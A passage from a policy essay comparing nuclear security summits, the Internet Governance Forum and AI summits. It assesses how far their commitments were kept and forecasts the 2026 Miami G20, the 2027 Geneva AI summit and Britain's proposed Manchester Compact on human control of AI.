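| Ratified from April 2010 to mid-2018 | 30 | 52 |

Most of the new ratifications came from countries outside the summits, so the IAEA's own campaign and the ordinary pace of parliamentary approval must account for many of them. But participants were more likely to ratify. Of the 35 that had not ratified by March 2010, 30 (86%) did so in the next eight years, compared with roughly 60% of outsiders that belonged to the original treaty. The gap is large, but the United States had invited governments with nuclear industries, which already had more reason to ratify.

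Cann, Davenport and Parker write that the summits "accelerated" long-held plans to remove material, which is probably accurate for much of the record. The summits sped up removals under programmes that already existed, helped the amendment enter into force some years early, and got governments into the habit of pledging and reporting.

### The decline after 2016

Tobey counted 137 commitments in the five action plans that leaders left to permanent bodies in 2016. Interpol did the most with its plan, and has trained police in Ukraine, Jordan, Mexico, Colombia and Peru to detect nuclear smuggling. The UN did relatively little. The IAEA had the longest plan, but its funds were limited and its members had other priorities. Leaders had not given the permanent bodies a deadline, and Davenport thinks the results were weak partly because nobody had to report on the plans.

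The participants tried to keep the sherpas together. Forty states formed a Nuclear Security Contact Group. Its mandate, published by govinfo, was to meet every year alongside the IAEA's General Conference and assess how governments were carrying out their commitments. Roth says that by 2020 the group was "floundering as it searched for new leadership". India also promised to host a 2018 summit on terrorism with weapons of mass destruction, but it never took place.

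High-level meetings continued at the IAEA, and at first their attendance grew. The agency's nuclear security conference drew 34 ministers in 2013, 47 in 2016 and a record 53 in 2020. Over the same years, governments brought fewer commitments, because nobody expected ministers to bring them. American diplomats tried to bring the summit custom of "house gifts", or national pledges, to these conferences, but few other governments took it up.

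In May 2024, the IAEA's nuclear security conference failed for the first time to agree on a ministerial declaration. *States Discuss Nuclear Security at IAEA* (Davenport, 2024) reports that more than 130 states took part and that Iran blocked the text. Diplomats told Roth that Iran objected to a passage promoting gender diversity. According to the IAEA's record, many states had agreed on the main points of the draft. Australia and Kazakhstan, the co-presidents, issued their own statement instead, and most participants endorsed it.

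The failure is weaker evidence of decline than it appears, because one government used its veto over a side issue and the others were ready to sign. Roth thinks the co-presidents' statement was bolder than a consensus text could have been, because it dealt with attacks on nuclear plants. He suggests that future conferences stop treating consensus as the measure of success.

The practical work gives more reason for concern. American officials helped to remove or account for some 600 kilograms of foreign nuclear material a year from 2010 to early 2014, but only about 40 kilograms a year, 160 in total, from 2020 to 2024. The easy stocks had gone by then, and the pandemic stopped much travel. But Roth also reports that by 2023 half of the countries with weapons-usable material had gone backwards on measures that reassure others about its security. In 2024 only one of them, Japan, had booked IAEA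 inspectors to review its protection.

It is hard to say how much of this would have happened if leaders had kept meeting. Relations between the major powers worsened everywhere. The Associated Press' *UN conference on nuclear non-proliferation fails to reach agreement* (2026) reports that the conference that reviews the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended in May 2026 without agreement for the third time in a row. That treaty had never depended on the summits. But the contact group was already in trouble before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Sethi wrote in 2020 that nuclear security had still not become routine work, the goal an American official had named three years earlier. The next IAEA conference is due in 2028, after a gap twice as long as the one between summits.

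### The Internet Governance Forum

Leaders at the information society summit in Tunis themselves requested the Internet Governance Forum, which first met in Athens in 2006 and has met every year since. The forum has a small secretariat in Geneva that depends on voluntary contributions, and its participants cannot take binding decisions. The UN General Assembly renewed the forum's initial five-year mandate for five more years in 2010 and for ten in 2015.

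In December 2025 the General Assembly held its twenty-year review of the summit and made the forum permanent. The review also gave governments a chance to look back at the targets they had set in Geneva. About 16% of the world's people used the internet in 2005, and about three quarters did by 2025. Leaders can take little credit for this, because phone companies built most of the networks for paying customers, and cheap smartphones account for much of the remaining growth. The voluntary Digital Solidarity Fund that leaders welcomed in Tunis closed after a few years.

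Supporters of the forum argue that its weakness is useful because, with no text to negotiate, government officials, engineers and campaigners can argue in public without defending a negotiating position. Groups in well over a hundred countries and regions have started forums of their own. Engineers have also used the meetings to promote internet exchange points, where local networks swap traffic directly instead of sending it through another continent, though they had other ways to spread the idea.

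The dispute that led to the forum was discussed there for years but settled elsewhere. In 2014 the US government announced that it would give up its special role in the naming system. ICANN's committees spent two years designing a replacement, and ICANN's contract with the US government ended in October 2016. The governments that had wanted more power over the internet also gained little. Two UN working groups tried to define the "enhanced cooperation" promised in Tunis, but neither could agree on recommendations.

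The forum ended a dispute that was about to wreck the leaders' summit and kept the two sides talking, but it did not change who controls the internet. Whether it counts as a success depends on which of these the leaders wanted. Its long life is weaker evidence of success than it seems, because a body that can't impose anything on anyone attracts little opposition. Unlike the nuclear contact group, it had a UN mandate that the General Assembly had to renew or drop by a fixed date, so governments could not simply forget about it.

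### What survived at the AI summits

Four products of the first two AI summits have survived the changes of host and theme.

| Product | Beginning | Later history |
|---|---|---|
| British testing institute | AI Safety Institute, November 2023 | Became the AI Security Institute in February 2025 |
| American testing institute | AI Safety Institute, announced November 2023 | Became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 |
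| International AI Safety Report | Commissioned at Bletchley Park | Interim edition in May 2024; full editions in January 2025 and February 2026 |
| Companies' safety commitments | 16 companies in Seoul, May 2024 | Four more joined; 12 of the 20 have published the policies they promised |

The institutes lasted because they belong to national governments and have their own budgets and staff, so France and India could not drop them when they hosted later summits. The British and American governments removed "safety" from their institutes' names when their priorities changed, and the work shifted somewhat towards crime and national security. Other countries set up similar institutes, and in November 2024 ten members, including the EU, launched a network to compare their testing methods.

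Yoshua Bengio is responsible for the International AI Safety Report as its chair, and a British-funded secretariat supports the work. The writers have a deadline because they aim to publish before each summit. The report makes no policy recommendations, so governments can welcome it without promising anything. That makes it easy to keep going, like the Internet Governance Forum, though the report at least gives ministers a common account of the evidence.

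The companies' promises are easier to check. In Seoul they agreed to publish, by the Paris summit in February 2025, how they would handle severe risks from their most advanced models. Each company would state what level of risk it considered intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level.

METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, found that 12 of the 20 companies had published such policies in 2025. Several, including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, did so in the week or so before the Paris summit, which suggests that the deadline prompted them to act, as it had governments in the nuclear summit series. Many of the other eight missed the deadline without any obvious penalty. A year later, the number had not grown. In the 2026 edition of the safety report, Bengio and his colleagues also counted 12 companies that had published or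 updated a policy during 2025.

Outsiders can check whether a company has published a safety policy, but it is much harder to check whether the policy would ever stop a release, because companies set their own thresholds and can revise them. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments by releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model before publishing full details of its safety tests. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped a pledge not to train a more capable model unless it could show in advance that its safeguards were adequate.

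No later summit made the companies report on what they had promised in Seoul. In New Delhi, the Indian government instead obtained new voluntary commitments from AI companies to share data about how people use AI and to test models in more languages. Legislators have done more to preserve the Seoul commitments. Since January 2026, a California law has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the European Union asks for something similar under its AI Act. Officials who had spent months arguing over voluntary policies could use them as a template when writing binding rules.

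### How researchers score compliance

The G7 and G20 Research Groups at the University of Toronto have scored summit promises for many years. They list every commitment in the leaders' texts and choose a sample, typically around twenty out of a hundred or more. Volunteers, many of them students, then search public sources for what each member did before the next summit. A member gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial and −1 for none.

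The researchers average these marks and convert them into a percentage:

percentage = 50 × (average mark + 1).

The long-run average compliance score is about 70% for the G20 and a little over 75% for the G7. These percentages are converted from an average mark, with each member given 1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance and −1 for none, so they don't show the share of promises that governments kept. A G20 score of 70% means an average mark of 0.4. With twenty members, that could mean 14 complied fully and 6 did nothing, since (14 − 6) ÷ 20 = 0.4. It could also mean that only 8 members, or 40%, did everything they promised and the other 12 complied partly. If every member complied partly, the score would be 50%.

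The scores are still useful for comparing summits or members, because the method stays much the same. They are less useful for tracking a promise over many years. In Pittsburgh in 2009, the G20's leaders promised to phase out inefficient fossil fuel subsidies over the medium term. By the International Energy Agency's estimate, governments worldwide spent more than $1 trillion subsidising fossil fuel consumption in 2022, a record. A member can earn marks for a reform in one year even if its subsidy spending is higher a decade later.

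### The objection from easy promises

A more basic problem is that a government can score well by promising very little. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made this argument about treaties in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They were answering scholars such as Abram and Antonia Chayes, who had noticed that states usually keep their agreements without the threat of punishment. The Chayeses concluded that states fail more often because of unclear wording or a lack of money and skill than because they decide to cheat, and that help therefore works better than sanctions.

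Downs and his colleagues replied that compliance has to be judged together with an agreement's depth, which is how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. States have little reason to cheat on a shallow agreement, but they usually have reason to cheat on a deep one, because each would gain by leaving the others to make the changes. A deep agreement will therefore hold only if the penalty for cheating is large enough to cancel that gain. When states comply almost perfectly with an agreement that nobody enforces, it most likely required little change.

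Suppose ten states each promise to give up one kilogram of uranium they would otherwise have kept, and nine do. Compliance is 90% and the gain is 9 kilograms. If each had promised 20 kilograms and five had delivered, compliance would be 50% and the gain 100 kilograms. A convener who wanted a high compliance rate would choose the first promise.

Part of the nuclear record fits the objection. Davenport says that because governments expected to have to report, they made commitments that were "achievable rather than aspirational". This is sensible, but it also raises the completion rate. A promise to host a workshop, for example, requires little of a government. Governments also did the simpler reactor conversions first and then slowed, as Downs and his colleagues would have expected.

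But their argument about cheating assumes that a state loses by acting when others don't. Tobey points out that a country is safer if it guards its own uranium, whatever its neighbours do, so states had little temptation to cheat. The obstacles were cost, reluctant scientists and slow ministries, which a leader could overcome without threatening anyone. In such cases, states can keep promises that really change their behaviour even without enforcement, as Ukraine did with its uranium.

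The objection is harder to answer for AI. A company that holds back a dangerous model may lose customers to a rival that doesn't, so the promise to stop is the kind that Downs, Rocke and Barsoom expected to fail without a penalty. A company gives up far less by publishing a policy, yet only 12 of the 20 kept their promise to do so.

The G7 and G20 scores do not measure depth. Measuring it properly would require estimating what each government would have done anyway, which researchers can rarely do with confidence. One approximation is to compare participants with similar states that stayed outside, as with the treaty amendment. Another is to check, before the summit, whether a government has already refused to do what it is about to promise. A convener learns more from one pledge that reverses a refusal than from several that repeat existing plans, even if that pledge takes longer to carry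 out.

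## Judging a summit in advance: the meetings planned for 2026 and 2027

Outside observers can estimate what a summit will produce before it opens by asking five questions, which cover most of what limited the earlier meetings. They can usually find the answers in public sources, though some appear only in the last few weeks before the summit.

| Question | Good sign | Bad sign |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage: what share of the technology do the confirmed participants control? | The governments that control most of it have accepted | The host talks only about the number of countries |
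| Rank: who will represent them? | Leaders' own offices have announced the trips | The host has announced them, or won't give names |
| Draft: is there a text? | Officials have circulated one and are arguing about wording | There are themes and speakers but no text, or the brackets are around money and control |
| Refusal: what can the others agree if one major power says no? | Willing states have a pledge they can sign alone | Everything needs unanimous consent |
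| Follow-up: who owns the work afterwards? | A named body with staff, money and a reporting date | "The next host" |

The weakest answer is usually the best guide to a summit's result, because a strong answer to one question rarely makes up for a weak answer to another. In Dublin in November 2026, the EU's leaders came in person and AI was on their agenda, but they had no draft decision on it and took none.

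The test fits the earlier summits well, which proves little, because those summits suggested the questions. Three coming meetings are a fairer trial.

### Estimating coverage for AI

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Konstantin Pilz and three colleagues, describes a public dataset of 500 AI supercomputers. As of March 2025, about 75% of the computing power in the dataset was in the United States, 15% in China, and about 10% in all other countries combined. The UN's scientific panel gives the same shares for the United States and China.

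Let *u* be 1 if the United States takes part and 0 if it doesn't, and let *c* do the same for China. Let *s* be the fraction of the remaining computing power that the other participants hold. Then, in percent,

coverage = 75*u* + 15*c* + 10*s*.

For the G20, *s* is uncertain because some large machines are in countries outside the group, such as the United Arab Emirates. The table therefore covers values from *s* = 0 to *s* = 1.

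| Who takes part | Coverage |
|---|---|
| The United States, China and others | 90–100% |
| The United States and others, without China | 75–85% |
| China and others, without the United States | 15–25% |
| Others only | 0–10% |

The dataset has serious limits. Pilz and his colleagues estimated that it held only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputing power. It is also old for this field, since they found that the power of the leading machines had been doubling every nine months. At that pace, the largest machine in November 2027 would be about twelve times as powerful as the largest in March 2025. The dataset counts machines by location, so a Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia adds to Malaysia's share.

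Chinese owners may also be more secretive than American ones. Suppose the dataset misses half of China's computing power and nobody else's. China's 15 units become 30 and the total becomes 115, so the American share falls to 65% and China's rises to 26%. A summit without the United States would then reach at most 35% of the total. The exact figures are unreliable, but this correction doesn't change the order of the four rows.

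For some risks, the table seems to understate China's importance relative to the United States. If one developer with 5% of the world's computing power releases a dangerous model for anyone to download, it matters little that the developers with the other 95% behaved well. Coverage is a better measure for promises whose benefits grow with each participant, such as sharing information about accidents, than for promises that one defector can undo.

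Pilz and his colleagues found that companies owned about 80% of the computing power in the dataset. If companies also own 80% of the American part, which is 75% of the total, pledges from American companies could still cover about 60% of the total even if their government signed nothing.

### Miami, December 2026

The G20's leaders meet on 14 and 15 December 2026 at Trump National Doral, a resort that President Trump's family owns. The summit is the group's first in the United States since 2009, according to *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (Ceballos, 2026).

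Miami does well on coverage because the United States and China are both members. A text that every member accepted would cover at least 90% of the computing power in the dataset, even without South Africa. The rank of those attending is more mixed, since Russia was expected to send its foreign minister. For AI, the main question is whether Xi Jinping attends every session or mainly meets Trump.

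Leaders can also draw on the joint statement on innovation that G20 ministers adopted at their meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 and 2 September. Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, called it "a historic moment of unity" in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026). As host, he had reason to praise it, but Washington and Beijing rarely agree on AI, so their consensus here is worth examining.

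Most of what the G20 ministers agreed was about using AI. They promised to try it in public services, measure the results and train workers. They also endorsed the "Carolina Principles", which favour investment in research, faster commercialisation and the use of existing rules where those are adequate. They wanted each government to write its own AI rules and "preserve national sovereignty", though they left room for international discussions. They referred several times to "secure and trustworthy" AI but did not mention losing control of it.

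The same week, a meeting of G20 finance ministers in Asheville, also in North Carolina, showed what happens if a major power refuses to agree. MLex's *G20 members agree to innovation statement, split with China on global trade* (2026) reports that China accepted only part of the text because it objected to passages on trade imbalances and debt. The Americans published the result as a *G20 Chair’s Statement* (U.S. Treasury, 2026). A host can always do this, but a chair's statement commits the other members to little.

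The sherpas' last meeting runs from 10 to 12 December and is meant to resolve the remaining disagreements, according to Focal News' *Doral Prepares for Final Sherpa Meeting Ahead of G20 Leaders' Summit* (2026). A final meeting that close to the summit's opening is normal for the G20, but it leaves a sherpa who needs a president's decision less than two days to get one.

The Miami summit is weakest on follow-up. In *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (Stan, 2026), a White House official says that the US will press the other members not to set up new AI oversight bodies. Britain, which takes over the G20 presidency next, has a very different plan.

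The leaders will therefore probably endorse the Chapel Hill statement or something close to it, and create no institution for AI. They are unlikely to make a commitment on severe risks. If they do, the test will have given too much weight to the host's stated goals.

### Geneva, June 2027

The next summit in the series that began at Bletchley Park takes place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. Switzerland confirmed in February 2026 that it would host, which gives it 16 months to prepare, about three times as long as Britain had in 2023.

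The Federal Council, Switzerland's seven-member government, set out its plans in August 2026. ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives the main points:

| | The Federal Council's outline |
|---|---|
| Motto | "Bridging Innovation and Trust" |
| Themes | AI as a source of innovation, well-being and social progress; the conditions for reliable and responsible AI |
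| Organising cost | Nearly 6 million Swiss francs |
| Leadership | Fabiola Gianotti, as the government's delegate |
| Lead ministry | Environment, transport, energy and communications |
| Sponsors | No influence over strategy, the official agenda or political results |

Gianotti, a physicist, ran CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, from 2016 to 2025. Her job for the summit includes shaping the themes, bringing in senior participants and helping any initiatives that result. CERN depends on governments paying for shared research over decades, so she knows more than most summit organisers about keeping international work going, but she has less obvious experience of persuading a reluctant president to attend.

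The rule on sponsors is a good sign, because companies that help pay for a summit may want a say in what governments ask of them. It is easier to refuse them in August, before the money arrives. Six million francs will pay for a meeting, but not for a fund or a permanent staff. Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026) calls the budget rather small, but reports that Albert Rösti, the minister in charge, still expects success.

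His account of the summit's purpose is less encouraging for anyone who wants safety commitments. In September he told a Swiss business audience that the most important aim was to show that Switzerland offers the best basis for investing in AI projects. He discussed the government's own role under the heading of "trust" and said that one country alone could not answer many of the questions about regulation. Ministers often stress investment to business audiences, but every host since Bletchley Park has found it easier to promote AI than to restrain it.

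The Geneva summit still has no published draft and no list of leaders attending. Switzerland's outline includes government representatives, which could mean presidents or deputy ministers. These gaps are a moderate weakness with six months to go and would be a serious one in May. A refusal by one government would do less damage than at the G20, since the AI summits have no fixed membership and about 60 states signed in Paris without the United States or Britain. The series also has no permanent secretariat to handle follow-up.

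On present evidence, the Geneva summit will produce a broad declaration and several smaller initiatives. Swiss officials could make it more useful to Britain, whose own summit is five months later, by proposing a short passage on reporting AI accidents and seeing who objects. British officials would then have about as long to revise the passage as they had to prepare the entire Bletchley Park summit.

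### The Manchester Compact

Britain will host the G20's leaders in Manchester in late November 2027. Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and told reporters in September that he wanted to broker a worldwide agreement on AI. He said Britain's relations with the EU, the United States and China, and the expertise of its AI Security Institute, could make it an "honest broker" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*).

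Burnham gave some detail of the plan on 30 November, when he appeared before the House of Commons Liaison Committee. *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reproduces the exchange. Burnham read from a letter in which the AI Security Institute told him that companies were using AI to build their next models, "with evidence that this is accelerating development". The institute said it was highly uncertain how far this would go, including whether AI could build better AI with no human involved.

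Burnham wants governments to agree a "Manchester Compact" in response. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), its core principle is that humans must always keep control of AI systems. It has four aims, three of which would take the G20 well beyond what its ministers accepted in Chapel Hill:

| Aim | What G20 ministers accepted in September 2026 | Likely difficulty |
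|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | "Human-centric" innovation | Defining control |
| Disclosure of risks and incidents | Nothing on AI incidents | Commercial secrets, and rivals who don't want to report failures to each other |
| Independent checks | Support for better ways to measure AI and for real-world testing on the way to market | Who does the checking |
| Beneficial use | Long passages on public services and skills | Very little |

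The risk for Britain is that the text will mostly cover beneficial use, the easy aim. Officials could write four pages on it and one sentence on each of the other aims, and the host could still announce that leaders had endorsed the whole Compact. The passages on disclosure and independent checks are therefore the ones to read first.

Human oversight has a longer history in the G20 than the Chapel Hill text suggests. In 2019, during Trump's first term, the group's leaders welcomed AI principles recommending safeguards "such as capacity for human determination". The ministers acknowledged those principles again in Chapel Hill. British officials could start from wording that Washington and Beijing have both accepted, although a general AI principle is much weaker than a rule for systems that help build their successors.

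Britain plans to seek this agreement before passing its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The case for waiting is that companies can move their work away from a country that regulates alone, and that a law drafted now might not match the agreement. But a host that wants other governments to require independent checks is more persuasive if it already requires them at home. Ukraine's uranium pledge was persuasive because Ukraine could carry it out. A British bill before the summer would give Burnham a similar national commitment to bring to the summit.

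### Where the major powers stand

In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, Krasodomski (2026) argues that Britain can use its presidency to lead on guardrails but needs the support of the United States and China. Neither country has ruled out every part of the Compact, but each has objected to something Burnham wants.

Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that the United States "rejects" a global attempt to regulate AI. ABC News' *Top AI leaders to meet with Trump at White House* (2026) reports that he had also called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". House Speaker Mike Johnson wanted companies to regulate themselves and warned that a moratorium would end the country's lead over China. Those statements leave little hope for an international inspector but more for voluntary principles, which the American government accepted in New Delhi and in Chapel Hill.

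China wants more international governance, but would prefer it to happen through the United Nations. At Chapel Hill, its vice-minister of commerce, Jiang Chenghua, called for a fair global system based on broad consensus, with the UN as the main channel for setting standards, according to Yicai's *二十国集团创新部长会议在美国北卡罗来纳州举行* (2026). He also defended open-source AI, which anyone can download and adapt. This may complicate independent checks, which would have to take place before a model's release because nobody can recall it afterwards. Chinese developers might see such checks as a way for their rivals to slow them down.

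China may be the easier of the two to persuade on human control itself. Xi had used almost the same words in Shenzhen eleven days before Burnham spoke to the committee.

Britain's plan conflicts with the Chinese position on standards from the start. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of an analysis by Politico, reports that Britain's first task in the G20 will be to win consensus on technical standards for developing advanced AI, and that Burnham hopes to unite rich countries around them. China, India and Brazil are also G20 members, and it would be hard to persuade them to accept a standard that rich countries wrote. Leaders could avoid part of the dispute by endorsing principles and leaving the technical standards to bodies that already write them, such as the ITU, a UN agency.

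The same report compares Burnham's plan with Gordon Brown's G20 presidency in 2009, after the financial crisis. Brown had an easier task in one respect, because banks had already collapsed when the leaders met in London, whereas Trump doubts that the worst dangers of AI exist. But the London summit is a useful precedent, because the leaders built on an existing group, the Financial Stability Forum, instead of creating a new regulator. They gave it more members and a stronger mandate, and renamed it the Financial Stability Board. The network of government institutes that test AI could grow in the same way, which Washington might accept more easily than a new body.

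The sovereignty sentence from Chapel Hill need not block this either, though opponents will quote it against any international check. If each government agreed to have advanced models tested by an independent institute of its own choosing, and to share its testing methods with the others, no foreign inspector would need to enter anyone's laboratory. Governments could choose lenient testers, but publishing the methods would let outsiders see the worst cases.

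Some will also doubt Burnham's claim to be an honest broker. In July, UnHerd (2026) cited an adviser who had told the Financial Times that Burnham's team wanted to move British AI policy away from a "US-centric model". That might please Beijing, but it could lead Washington to distrust the host.

### Three possible results in Manchester

When Burnham described the Compact, Britain had twelve months left before the summit, as long as Obama had before the first nuclear summit. That is too little time to agree a treaty. Three results are realistic, and the first two could happen together.

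| | Consensus text | Pledge by willing states | Process with a date |
|---|---|---|---|
| What leaders would do | Adopt a passage on human control in the communiqué | Sign a separate promise on disclosure and checks | Order officials to negotiate and report back |
| Coverage | 90% or more | At most 10% if neither main power signs; much more if companies do | 90% or more in the talks, nothing promised yet |
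| Evidence by June 2027 | Washington and Beijing publish matching words on human control | Several governments co-sponsor a draft | Members agree a mandate but not the substance |
| Evidence by mid-October | Only wording is still in brackets | Leaders' offices and companies name themselves as signatories | A chair, members and a deadline |
| How it could disappoint | Too vague to change anyone's conduct | The main developers stay outside | The next host drops it |

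A consensus text would make the strongest headline. The best early evidence that one is likely would come from the Super Intelligence Dialogue between the United States and China, because other members would find it hard to refuse wording that those two had already agreed on. A consensus text would look less likely if the United States demanded that it repeat the sovereignty language but delete any reference to independent checks, or if China insisted that the subject belongs at the UN, where the Global Dialogue holds its second session in 2027.

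The case for a pledge by willing states is stronger than their computing power suggests. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argues that middle powers, meaning influential states below the rank of the United States and China, increasingly see the need to cooperate and that Britain should help them do so. These states own few of the machines that run AI, but they buy a great deal of it. If Britain, Japan, Canada, South Korea and the EU agreed that their public services would use only models whose developers reported serious incidents, companies outside those countries would have a reason to comply, which a promise to "promote transparency" would not give them. Observers can judge a draft pledge by whether it changes what the signatories themselves will buy, test or publish.

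A pledge could harden the division between signatories and other states. The circulars from the nuclear summits attracted few new signatures for roughly that reason. Britain can reduce the risk by opening the text to every state from the first day and showing China and the United States the draft before anyone signs it.

A summit that produces only a process with a deadline has often failed. The working group on internet governance was an exception because leaders gave it definite questions and a deadline before their next summit. South Korea would be a natural choice to lead such a process, since it co-hosted the Seoul AI summit and is due to host the G20 in 2028. It would be a good sign if Britain revived the troika of hosts that the United States suspended and put South Korean officials in the drafting team by the summer. If Britain offers only a "continuing dialogue" in October, with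 no chair and no question to answer, it will not have set up a meaningful process.

As of December 2026, the most likely result is a general sentence in the communiqué on human control, alongside a firmer pledge by a smaller group. Very roughly, there is a 60% chance that all the members present accept such a sentence, and perhaps a 15% chance that they also agree to independent checks. Agreement on the sentence is fairly likely because both main powers have accepted similar voluntary language before. Independent checks are unlikely because they require somebody to give up control over a release, and the White House has told members not to build the bodies that would carry them out. A serious AI accident during 2027 could quickly change both estimates.

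Britain has to start work on the pledge before it knows whether consensus has failed. If officials wait until negotiators reach the last disputed passages in mid-October, they will have about six weeks to find signatories, settle what each country will do and get the countries' finance ministries to approve it. Officials need a draft ready by the time delegates meet in Geneva in June.
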